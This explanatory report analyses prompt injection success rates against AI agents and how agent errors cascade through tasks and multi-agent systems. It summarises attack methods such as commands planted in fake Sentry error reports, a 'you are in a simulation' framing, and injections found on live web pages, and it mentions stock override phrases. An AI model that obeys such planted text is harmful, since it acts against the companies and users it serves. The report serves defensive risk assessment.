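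Attacks succeeded most often against agents with business tools (4.82%), the closest match to an invoice agent, followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). More capable models were not reliably safer, as the correlation between capability and attack success was weak and statistically insignificant. The model's family mattered more.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and several developers helped with the scenarios or commented on the paper, so it was not wholly independent of the companies whose models it tested. However, participants saw the models only under anonymous names, so they are unlikely to have gone easier on any one company.

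### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish a system card describing the tests they ran on each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports 99.79% robustness to indirect injection, up from 96.23%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly an eighteenfold drop. The card reports 99.99% robustness to direct injection.

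These are OpenAI's own figures, and the attacks come from its automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra to resist injection, so the result may overstate its resistance if outside attackers use methods that GPT-Red does not. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5 include results from a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Against the previous model, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

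An outside benchmark deserves more weight than a developer's own. However, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that had worked on their models in its competition, so a later model could have improved partly because its developer trained it on similar attacks.

The two companies' tests can also rank models' safety differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists OpenAI's indirect-injection rates for the three GPT-5.6 models as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol is the weakest of the three by that measure but the most robust on the Gray Swan benchmark.

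Anthropic reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. This is a very good result, but it doesn't rule out a rate that would matter to a company that receives a lot of email.

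### Why one model has so many rates

Tests of Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the results depend on the method. The last three figures in this table come from a Gray Swan benchmark covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Dziemian and colleagues.

| What the test counted | Result for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the 2026 competition | 0.5% |
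| Reruns of 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one participant succeeded | 35.1% |
| One "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
| Ten such attacks | 33.6% |
| A hundred such attacks | 63% |

The 0.5% success rate counts every attempt by every participant, including clumsy first tries. Excluding attacks that never worked on any model raises it to 2.5%, and using attacks chosen for their strength raises it to 4.7%. Dziemian and colleagues call their competition rates an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, because the participants knew so much. That bound seems too low, since a skilled attacker could succeed more often than the average participant.

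The number of attempts matters even more. The attack success rate was 4.7% for a single attempt and 63% for a hundred, so the higher figure better reflects the risk from an attacker who can send a hundred emails. On the same benchmark, rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%.

Safeguards outside the model can also lower the success rate. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that Anthropic's safeguards cut the rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5% in a test of Opus 4.8. Safeguards helped less in an earlier test of Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, where VentureBeat reports that a series of 200 attempts broke through 78.6% of the time without them and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed even without safeguards.

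Letting a model reason before it acts has no consistent effect on how often it is hijacked. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's hijacking rate in the browser fell from 0.5% to zero when Anthropic turned extended reasoning off. In Gray Swan's reruns, however, Kimi K2 was hijacked slightly less often with reasoning (30%) than without it (35%). A company can't assume that a rate measured under one configuration applies to the one it has bought.

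### From a rate to a risk

A small success rate can still produce a large risk if an agent reads enough hostile text. If each hostile document has the same probability *p* of hijacking the agent, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* documents is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* documents fail to hijack the agent. With *p* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one hijack is about 10% after 100 hostile documents and 63% after 1,000. At the 0.21% that OpenAI reports for Astra, the chance reaches 50% after about 330 documents.

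Here *k* counts only hostile documents, and few companies know how many they receive. An invoice agent may read thousands of attachments a month, but most are ordinary bills, so applying the formula to all of them would greatly exaggerate the danger.

Repeated hijacking attempts succeeded less often than they would if each attempt were independent. For Opus 4.5, a 4.7% chance per attempt would give a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, a 0.2% chance per attempt would give about 3.0% over 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%.

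The likely reason is that an average hides differences between tasks. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance per attempt against one task in fifty and no chance against the rest, for an average of 0.2%. Fifteen attempts on each task would succeed against the weak one about 79% of the time but raise the average to only 1.6%. A company whose agent performs the weak task faces a far higher risk than the average implies.

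Successful attacks can also be reused. In Gray Swan's reruns, attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on it again at least half the time. The 44 attacks in the rerun collection that had broken Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. An attacker who finds one such email can send it to every company that uses the same product, and the companies would then be harmed at the same time.

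One family of nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks on several models began to succeed more often after a few thousand attempts. Dziemian and colleagues tentatively attribute this to participants finding effective methods and reusing them. Across the whole competition, however, the success rate stayed roughly constant.

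### Hostile instructions on live web pages

A Google study of Common Crawl offers some evidence of how much hostile text agents encounter on the public web. Common Crawl is a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers looked for known injection patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms.

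That second step is necessary because many harmless pages contain instructions for AI. For example, Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins its report on live attacks by telling AI readers not to follow the commands it reproduces.

Google's survey, published in April 2026, found pranks, helpful guidance for AI systems, attempts to manipulate search results, text to keep agents away and some malicious instructions, as Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* describes. Unit 42 drew on data from its own security products and reported its first case of someone trying to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Mark0, in *Fooling AI Agents*, lists further aims from that report, including unauthorised payments. A third survey, Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes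 ten verified examples from live sites. Sorted by what the author of the page wanted, the findings look like this:

| Aim | Google | Unit 42 | Forcepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak data | Data theft | – | Theft of the keys that programs use to log in to services |
| Alter a decision or record | Manipulation of search results | Evasion of advertisement review; search manipulation; unauthorised payments | Financial fraud |
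| Destroy data or block work | Deletion of a user's files; text that deters agents | Data destruction | Data destruction; denial of service |
| No harmful aim | Pranks; helpful guidance | – | – |

A dash means only that the accounts of that survey do not list the aim. Some entries could also be classified differently. For example, a website owner who deters agents may just want to keep them off the site, and an instruction to delete files threatens integrity as well as availability.

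All three companies found people trying to do more than steal data, but their surveys contain little evidence of how well those attempts work. Google thought the file-deletion text it found was unlikely to work. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that it mostly found individual website authors running experiments or pranks, without the advanced methods in recent research. Google also saw a 32% relative increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, though three months is a short period from which to project a trend.

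The surveys probably miss the most careful attackers. Forcepoint found its examples by searching for stock phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. A forged processing notice written like ordinary accounts-department prose would contain none of them. Google's data cover mainly static pages and exclude social media, as Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* points out. A survey of public pages also cannot count the hostile attachments in company mailboxes, and an accounts department would need that number for the exposure formula.

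### The 85% claim about coding agents

In June 2026, reports circulated of an attack that hijacked coding agents 85% of the time. The claim comes from Tenet Security, which sells protection for agents. The company's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and other software. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a project's public key, which developers routinely place in a website's code, where any visitor can find it.

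The attacker uses the key to submit a false error report. The report includes a command under a heading that looks like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report through its Sentry tool, mistakes the command for the recommended fix and runs it with the developer's permissions.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, named after Tenet's term for the attack, reports that the 85% success rate came from controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It doesn't give the number of trials or a separate rate for each product. Tech Jacks Solutions also notes that the figure is Tenet's own. Until someone repeats the test and publishes the counts, the 85% is best treated as evidence that the attack often works under favourable conditions.

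Tenet also identified 2,388 organisations with exposed keys. An exposed key does harm through this route only if a developer's agent reads the error reports, so this figure counts potential targets. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran test code that Tenet had planted. They ran it outside the laboratory, but the code was a harmless package that the researchers controlled. Tech Jacks Solutions calls the episode an "active exploit campaign", a stronger claim than Tenet makes about its own research.

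Tenet's attack succeeded 85% of the time, far more often than attacks in other tests of coding agents. Participants in the Gray Swan competition succeeded in 2.51% of their attempts on coding agents, and Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in Anthropic's coding test. The 85% and 2.51% rates could both be right, because the second is an average for coding attacks in general, while Tenet tested one polished attack in a situation that suited it. A developer had asked the agent to act on the same reports that contained the command, so the agent could hardly do its job without taking them seriously. Tenet's attack also only had to make the agent run a command, and the agent's final reply didn't have to conceal it.

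### Long workflows and separate kinds of harm

Most of these tests end soon after the agent reads the planted text. The agent in Gray Swan's competition had one turn, so the attacker could not build a false history over several messages, the way the supplier in the earlier example slowly changes how an agent treats freight charges. A success rate for one agent also does not show what happens downstream. If a test ended when the invoice agent changed a supplier's bank details, it would miss the payment agent's transfer and any check that might have stopped it.

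A longer workflow gives an attacker more places to plant text and more time for it to take effect, but it also gives the company more chances to notice the attack. Attack success rates measured over a single turn don't show which effect is larger.

Newer benchmarks have begun to use longer tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, which covers shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some of the outside instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, so an agent cannot pass by ignoring them all. This makes it a more realistic test for an agent handling an accounts mailbox than one in which every outside instruction is hostile, but shopping and daily errands are still quite different from a month of supplier payments.

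The scoring is also too coarse to show a business what it might lose. The 2025 competition counted confidentiality breaches separately, but its "prohibited action" category could cover both an altered record and a deleted one. The 2026 competition reported its headline results by model and type of agent. In one scenario, the attacker makes an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The message is still in the mailbox, but the user does not learn of the deadline in time. A single success rate gives this attack the same weight as a stolen password or a hidden flaw in a company's code.

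Researchers could improve scoring without a new kind of test. AgentDojo already checks what changed in the simulated workplace, so they could label each change as a disclosure, a false entry or a loss of access and report a rate for each. They could also record whether the change was reversible and how long work stopped.

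## How one false belief spreads through a single agent's work

Attack success rates leave out failures that no attacker caused. An invoice agent can misread a supplier's number on a poor scan, use the wrong number in its next step and eventually get the wrong company paid. If nothing catches the mistake early, each step that relies on it makes it look more like an established fact.

### What OWASP means by cascading hallucination

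OWASP uses the term cascading hallucination for cases where an agent generates inaccurate information and its memory, its tools or other agents then reinforce it. The error goes on to affect several decisions. In the example in OWASP's threat guide, which involves no attacker, one agent mistakes an anomalous financial transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents validate that judgement and act on it.

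The guide's formal entry, T5 ("cascading hallucination attacks"), describes attackers who exploit a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. In all four of its scenarios, someone plants the false information, such as an invented treatment guideline in a medical assistant or a false exchange rate in a currency-trading agent. But the entry also identifies reflection, self-critique and memory recall as processes that make hallucinations worse in single agents, and these processes can reinforce an accidental error as easily as a planted one.

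A cascading hallucination therefore does not need an attacker. A cascade that starts with an accidental error can spread in the same way as one that an attacker seeds, as with the forged invoice, but only a seeded cascade leaves planted text for an investigator to find.

Either kind requires some errors to lead to others. Ten unrelated mistakes in ten steps are not a cascade. Many experiments count the errors at the end of a task without tracing which ones led to others, so they can show that errors accumulate but not that one error caused the next.

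### A misread supplier number

Suppose Northgate Bearings, supplier number 20718, sends the invoice company a scanned bill for $18,400. The invoice agent's model misreads the supplier number as 20178, which belongs to a separate firm, Northgate Brakes. The model states the wrong number in its first step, and the software adds that statement to the prompt. A check digit, a final digit calculated from the others, could catch the error at this point because common schemes detect most swaps of neighbouring digits.

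In the next step, the model plans to look up "supplier 20178". Nothing in the plan shows that the number came from an unclear scan. The agent might still notice the mistake if it looked at the scan again, but not by re-reading the plan.

The agent then uses the number in a tool call. The supplier database returns a complete and genuine record for 20178, which looks like confirmation but shows only that some supplier has that number. The company name in the record differs from the name on the invoice, and a simple code check comparing the two could stop the task. Instead, the model explains the difference by stating that Northgate Bearings is a trading name of Northgate Brakes. The model produced this second hallucination to make sense of the first.

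The agent finds purchase order 4471, sees that the amounts agree and marks the invoice as matched under supplier 20178. The order contains the correct supplier number, and the agent has no permission to alter orders, so comparing the supplier number with the one on the order would be the most reliable check in the process. If the company's procedure compares only the amounts, the false number enters an official record, and the payment agent will send the money to Northgate Brakes.

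Finally, the agent saves a note that bills from Northgate Bearings belong under supplier 20178. A month later, Northgate Bearings sends a legible invoice. The agent retrieves its note and replaces the correct number with the wrong one. It now has two apparent sources for the false number, the note and last month's record, but both come from the same misreading. If the note had included the number's source, a single reading of a poor scan, the agent would have had a reason to check it. Without that, the first independent evidence of the error may be a call from the unpaid supplier.

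*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail on long tasks, calls this pattern history error accumulation and says it can start with a wrong ID. It describes agents that patch the immediate problem instead of re-examining their earlier assumptions. The invoice agent made such a patch when it invented the trading name. The original error is hard to find because the resulting work can be internally consistent and still wrong.

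### Models that build on their own errors

Researchers observed something like the trading-name explanation in early chatbots. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions whose answers were easy to verify, such as whether a number is prime. The models usually committed themselves in the first word and then justified the answer. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.)

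The researchers then showed the same models their false supporting claims in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had often made claims they could identify as false when asked about them separately, apparently to stay consistent with an earlier answer. The researchers call this snowballing.

Asking the models to reason before answering made them much more accurate, but when they still answered wrongly, their reasoning usually contained a snowballed claim. Both models are now obsolete, and the researchers chose questions likely to cause snowballing, so the percentages do not describe current products. The experiment is still useful because it separates a model's lack of knowledge from its tendency to make further false claims in support of an earlier mistake.

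This tendency can take effect more often in a longer task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, a model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without reasoning first.

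A long prompt can also reduce accuracy, so Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of past errors separately. They replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones, varied the share that was wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Several of the largest open models were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but also did worse as the errors increased.

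The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering, whose accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier totals, which may be why the errors did not affect them. This is encouraging for companies that use reasoning models, but keeping a running total is a simple task. An invoice agent cannot ignore its earlier findings, because it needs the supplier number from the first step to complete the fourth.

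The researchers also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was correct.

In a more recent single-author preprint, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) claims that larger models are more prone to snowballing. Chakrabarti examined long answers from small open models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size and reached 1.71 in a model with eight billion parameters.

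The title overstates the problem. After a supported claim, the share of unsupported claims fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. After an unsupported claim, the shares were about 80% and 50%, calculated from the ratios. The largest model was therefore more reliable in both situations, although an unsupported claim increased its error rate more. The study covers writing rather than tool use, and all its models are much smaller than those companies usually choose for agents.

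### Reflection, self-critique and memory recall

OWASP says these three mechanisms reinforce hallucinations, but its guide also describes reflection as a way for an agent to learn from the results of past actions, and self-critique as a way to find and correct errors. Experiments support both the warning and the benefits, depending on what information the agent has when it reviews its work.

Reflection depends on an accurate history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) by stopping agents partway through a task, editing the history and letting another model continue. In one test, the agent had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers selected 319 moments when an agent had already entered a wrong value, left that value in place, and measured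 how many of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, were correct at the end.

| What the continuing model found in the history | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50% |
| The original error and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original error and a note that identified it and gave the right value | 66% |
| A false entry in which the agent had already set the right value | 44% |

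The last two histories both contained the correct answer, so a model that copied it should have done well with either. But the false entry made the results worse than no edit. The model may use the history as a list of what remains to be done, in which case the false entry would have made the square look finished. The two histories also differed in other ways, including who appeared to have written the correct value, so the experiment does not establish the cause.

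In a second test, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the message that agents receive after writing to a database. When the write had not taken effect, agents completed 28% of tasks after a success message, compared with 45% after a failure message. When the write had taken effect, the success message raised the completion rate from 38% to 49%.

An accurate success message can also mislead an agent. In 393 (37%) of the 1,074 grid task runs that agents declared complete, they left a wrong value in place that a success message had confirmed. The software had stored exactly what the agent asked it to store. In the invoice example, the database can likewise confirm that it has recorded supplier 20178, and the agent can then mistake a successful update for a correct one. The grid tasks were deliberately difficult, so 37% is not an estimate of how often this happens in business.

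These findings matter for any company with long-running agents, because the software usually shortens old history to make room in the prompt. A summary that leaves out a failed attempt can remove the only evidence that a record needs correcting.

Self-critique has had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the running total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new addition. This improved the early accuracy of one family of models, but the extra text filled the prompt and made performance collapse sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Removing older turns from the prompt worked better, but a model keeping a running total needs only the latest sum. An invoice agent would lose its best evidence if the original invoice were removed.

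Zhang and colleagues got their high recognition rates by questioning the model in a new session that did not contain its original answer. A company could similarly have a second model read the scan without seeing the first model's result. A second model given only the plan may approve it, because the plan's account of supplier 20178 is consistent.

Checks that measure a model's uncertainty may also miss later errors in a chain. One common method asks a model the same question several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. Chakrabarti found that this measure was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. Once the first falsehood is in the text, the model can continue from it with apparent confidence. Such a check is therefore most likely to work before the agent acts on its first reading.

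The evidence on memory recall is less direct. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested whether agents' repairs lasted on 185 tasks where they had previously made mistakes. With an ordinary retry, 52.4% of repairs held at the second encounter and 42.9% at the third. When the agent had to save a lesson from the repair, the figures were 76.9% and 67.3%. Memory can therefore preserve a correction as well as an error. The experiment did not plant false notes, so it cannot show how often an agent would follow the false note about Northgate Bearings.

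### Documents that pass through many edits

An error can also persist in the work itself, even if the agent remembers nothing. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They measured the damage by asking a model to make a change and then reverse it, which should restore the original document. In one accounting task, the model split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into date order.

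The researchers repeated this with different changes until each document had been through 20 edits. Each edit was made in a new session, so the model never saw its earlier conversation and only the document could carry an error forward. A program then scored how much of the original document's meaning survived in each result. It ignored differences in layout, but a changed quantity could lower the score sharply.

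After 20 edits, the average loss was 50% across all 19 models and 25% across the three strongest at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. Loss is measured with a weighted score, so a 25% loss does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Most models could edit Python code without loss, but even the best model scored at least 98%, the researchers' standard for reliable work, in only 11 of the 52 fields.

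Most of the damage happened suddenly, when a model that had made several nearly perfect pairs of edits lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair. Failures of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had included at least one such failure. Finding the first few edits flawless would therefore give an employee little assurance about the rest.

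Weaker models mainly deleted material, while the strongest more often changed it incorrectly. This can make a stronger model's errors harder to detect. For example, counting the rows in a supplier list will reveal a deleted row but not an altered account number.

When the researchers gave four models tools to read and write files and run code, all four did worse, by an average of 6 percentage points. The software was basic, so a well-designed commercial agent might do better. Larger documents and irrelevant background files, both common in office work, also increased the damage.

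The losses slowed over time, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of a document's content after the first two edits. At that rate, about 56% would have remained after ten pairs of edits, but 71.5% did. A longer test of 100 edits left just under 59%. One likely reason is that some documents were much easier to damage than others and suffered most of their losses early.

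The experiment clearly shows that errors accumulate in a document. It offers less evidence of a cascade, because it does not separate new mistakes from those a model made by relying on earlier ones. Models have improved quickly on this test. GPT-4o kept 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%, and developers have released stronger models since.

### The arithmetic of errors and repairs

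The usual account of long agent tasks starts with a constant error rate. If an agent performs each step correctly with probability *p*, every step is independent and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is

P(no error) = *p*^*n*

At 99% per step, an agent finishes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the number of steps, *H*, at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

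*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With *p* = 99%, the success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps. With *p* = 99.9%, it takes about 693 steps. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore lets an agent attempt tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that an agent never repairs an error. Suppose instead that at each step a correct task goes wrong with probability *e* and a task in error recovers with probability *r*. If *x*(*n*) is the share of tasks in error after *n* steps, the next share is

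*x*(*n* + 1) = *x*(*n*) × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *x*(*n*)) × *e*

The first term counts tasks that were already in error and stayed there, and the second counts tasks that have just gone wrong. If every task starts correctly, the solution is

*x*(*n*) = *e* / (*e* + *r*) × (1 − (1 − *e* − *r*)^*n*)

With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.05, 17% of tasks are in error after 100 steps, compared with 63% without repair. Even a 5% chance of repair at each step therefore makes a considerable difference, although correcting an error takes 20 steps on average. The share of tasks in error eventually levels off at *e*/(*e* + *r*), where new errors and repairs balance.

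Agents repair many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed the web or worked with desktop applications. They identified 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. In 172 of these recoveries, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error and resolved it by continuing to work.

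The recovery rate was about 55% for the desktop tasks and 33% for the web tasks. The web recordings did not include screenshots, so the researchers may have missed some recoveries there. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Some of that difference may arise because easy tasks are easier to complete and their errors are easier to repair.

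Duan and colleagues also report that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from a later error of the same type. This fits the grid experiment, in which an error that was visible in the history did less harm than one that was hidden. Self-conditioning may therefore depend on both how many mistakes the agent has made and whether it has noticed them.

The 52% recovery rate is a share of all errors, so it cannot serve as *r*, which is a chance per step. It also suggests that a single value of *r* is too simple. Suppose half of all errors have a 5% chance of being repaired at each step and the other half are permanent, with each kind arising independently at 0.5% per step. After 100 steps, about 45% of tasks would be in error, mostly from permanent errors. An agent that can correct many kinds of mistake may therefore still often be in error because of a few kinds it never notices.

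Repairs also come too late for some actions. In the example with *r* = 0.05, 17% of tasks are in error at step 100, but 63% have been in error at some point. If the company sends a payment at step 100, 17% of payments will be based on an error. If the agent also takes irreversible actions earlier, the share of tasks with at least one wrong action will be higher, up to 63%. When the invoice agent corrects the supplier number in its records, this does not reverse the bank transfer to Northgate Brakes, so the company has to recover the money separately.

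### A test of the constant-error model

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes figures that allow a simple test of the constant-error model. It rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. METR has since revised the set, and newer models reach the same success rates on longer tasks, but the relation between the two figures is still informative.

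If errors occur at a constant rate for each minute of human work, the chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length *h*:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

For Opus 4.5, *h* is 289 minutes. Solving for an 80% chance of success gives *t* = 289 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 93 minutes. The measured time was 27 minutes, less than a third of that, so the model was much less reliable on short tasks than its performance on long ones would suggest.

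Self-conditioning cannot explain this gap. If errors became more frequent as a task went on, the model would do relatively well on short tasks and deteriorate quickly on longer ones, so the 80% point would come even later than 93 minutes.

Differences in difficulty can explain this, as they probably did for repeated hijacking attempts. Suppose the model's chance of success halves with every 20 minutes of task length on three tasks in ten, and with every ten hours on the other seven. Each group follows the constant-error formula exactly, but together they give a success rate of 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, almost the same as METR's figures. At 27 minutes, most failures come from the difficult group. At 289 minutes, the model almost always fails those tasks but still completes most of the others.

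Many other mixtures would fit the same two numbers, and METR's estimates have wide margins of error. At the invoice company, clean digital invoices might belong to the easier group and poor scans to the harder one, so the company would learn more from a separate error rate for each than from an average.

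## How errors pass between agents, and when they grow or die out

The invoice agent's misreading of a supplier number caused no loss until the payment agent acted on it. OWASP stresses this step from one agent to the next in T5, its entry on cascading hallucinations. It says that in systems with several agents, misinformation can "propagate and amplify" through the messages agents exchange and eventually cause the whole system to fail. In ASI08, cascading failures, OWASP makes a similar claim about any fault that spreads to further agents, sessions or workflows, including one that begins with a broken tool.

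An error spreads when another agent accepts it. It grows only if more agents accept it or if it gets worse as they repeat it. Agents can also correct one another, which is a common reason for using several of them. Researchers have measured both the spread and the correction of errors, and their results differ widely.

### Routes between agents

Errors pass between agents most directly through messages, which often state a conclusion without the evidence behind it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how cascades arise when agents treat one another's outputs as premises and when repetition makes a claim more persuasive. Repetition is poor evidence if every copy comes from the same source. Attackers can also exploit this effect by forging messages to make agents believe that the others have reached a consensus, a scenario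 OWASP includes under T12, agent communication poisoning.

Agents can also mislead each other through shared memory, without exchanging messages. In OWASP's example, an attacker writes a false refund policy into memory that several customer service agents use. Every agent that consults the policy then gives the wrong refunds. The invoice company's supplier file works the same way. Unlike an error in a message, which may disappear when the task ends, an error in a shared record can mislead any agent that reads it later.

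Delegation turns a false claim into part of an instruction. If an orchestrating agent tells another agent to prepare a payment to supplier 20178, the second agent's task is to prepare the payment, so it may not question the number. OWASP describes an attacker who passes a request for access back and forth between agents that depend on each other. The system eventually grants access because it assumes an earlier agent validated the request.

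Approvals can fail for a similar reason. In another OWASP scenario, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several low-privilege agents. Because the approval is split among them, the transaction avoids a manual check. Agents can also approve an accidental error. For example, the invoice agent may mark an invoice as matched after comparing only the amounts. If the payment agent takes "matched" to mean that someone also checked the supplier, the company wrongly believes that the supplier check is in place.

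The last route is through people. An employee who follows an agent's advice acts with their own permissions, so the agent's error can lead to changes that the agent could not have made itself. Restricting the agent's tools therefore gives little protection against this kind of cascade. According to reports in March 2026, a Meta employee acted on an agent's wrong advice and exposed data, causing a loss of confidentiality.

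### A simple model of spread

Suppose that each agent holding a false claim passes it to *k* others, and that each of them adopts it with probability *q*. On average, every misled agent then misleads *kq* more. Those agents mislead (*kq*)² in the next round, and so on. If *kq* is below 1, the expected number of affected agents, including the first, is

*N* = 1 + *kq* + (*kq*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *kq*)

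With *k* = 3 and *q* = 0.2, *kq* is 0.6 and the error affects 2.5 agents on average before it dies out. With *q* = 0.4, *kq* is 1.2, so each round affects 20% more agents on average than the one before. In practice, the growth stops when there are no new agents left for the error to reach.

A company could cross the threshold by connecting more agents to the same shared record, even if each agent is no more likely to accept an error than before. At *q* = 0.2, an error grows on average once each agent passes it to more than five others.

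Even at *kq* = 1.2, about 56% of cascades die out by chance, usually because the first few agents reject the claim. A company could watch several errors disappear and wrongly conclude that its agents reliably correct each other.

The model assumes that agents pass on a claim once. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a fuller model in which an agent repeats the claim in every round until it gives it up. Each repetition persuades a given neighbour with probability *β*, and an agent abandons the claim with probability *δ* per round. If every agent sends its output to *k* others, a small error tends to grow when

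*kβ* / *δ* > 1

For networks with uneven connections, Xie and colleagues replace *k* with the network's spectral radius, which measures how strongly its connections can amplify a signal. When *δ* = 1, each agent repeats the claim for only one round, and the condition is the same as in the simple model. With *k* = 3 and *β* = 0.2, the ratio is 0.6 and the error dies out. If agents keep repeating the claim for ten rounds on average, *δ* is 0.1, the ratio rises to 6, and the same error can spread. The ratio shows whether an error will grow, not how many agents it will mislead.

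Xie and colleagues fitted this model to experiments with a planted falsehood and estimated *δ* at between 0 and 0.025, so agents that had accepted the falsehood almost never gave it up.

The threshold is less useful for a short chain. At the invoice company, one agent passes records to one other, so *k* is 1 and *kq* cannot exceed 1. Yet the payment agent accepts whatever the supplier record contains, so nearly every error gets through. In a one-way chain of *n* agents, a false claim reaches the last agent with probability *q*^(*n* − 1). If *q* is 0.92, the rate Xie and colleagues fitted to a chain-like system, the claim reaches the end of a five-agent chain about 72% of the time. Under the model, this error counts as one that dies out, but if the last agent can send money, the company may already have paid the wrong supplier.

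### An experiment in which errors shrank

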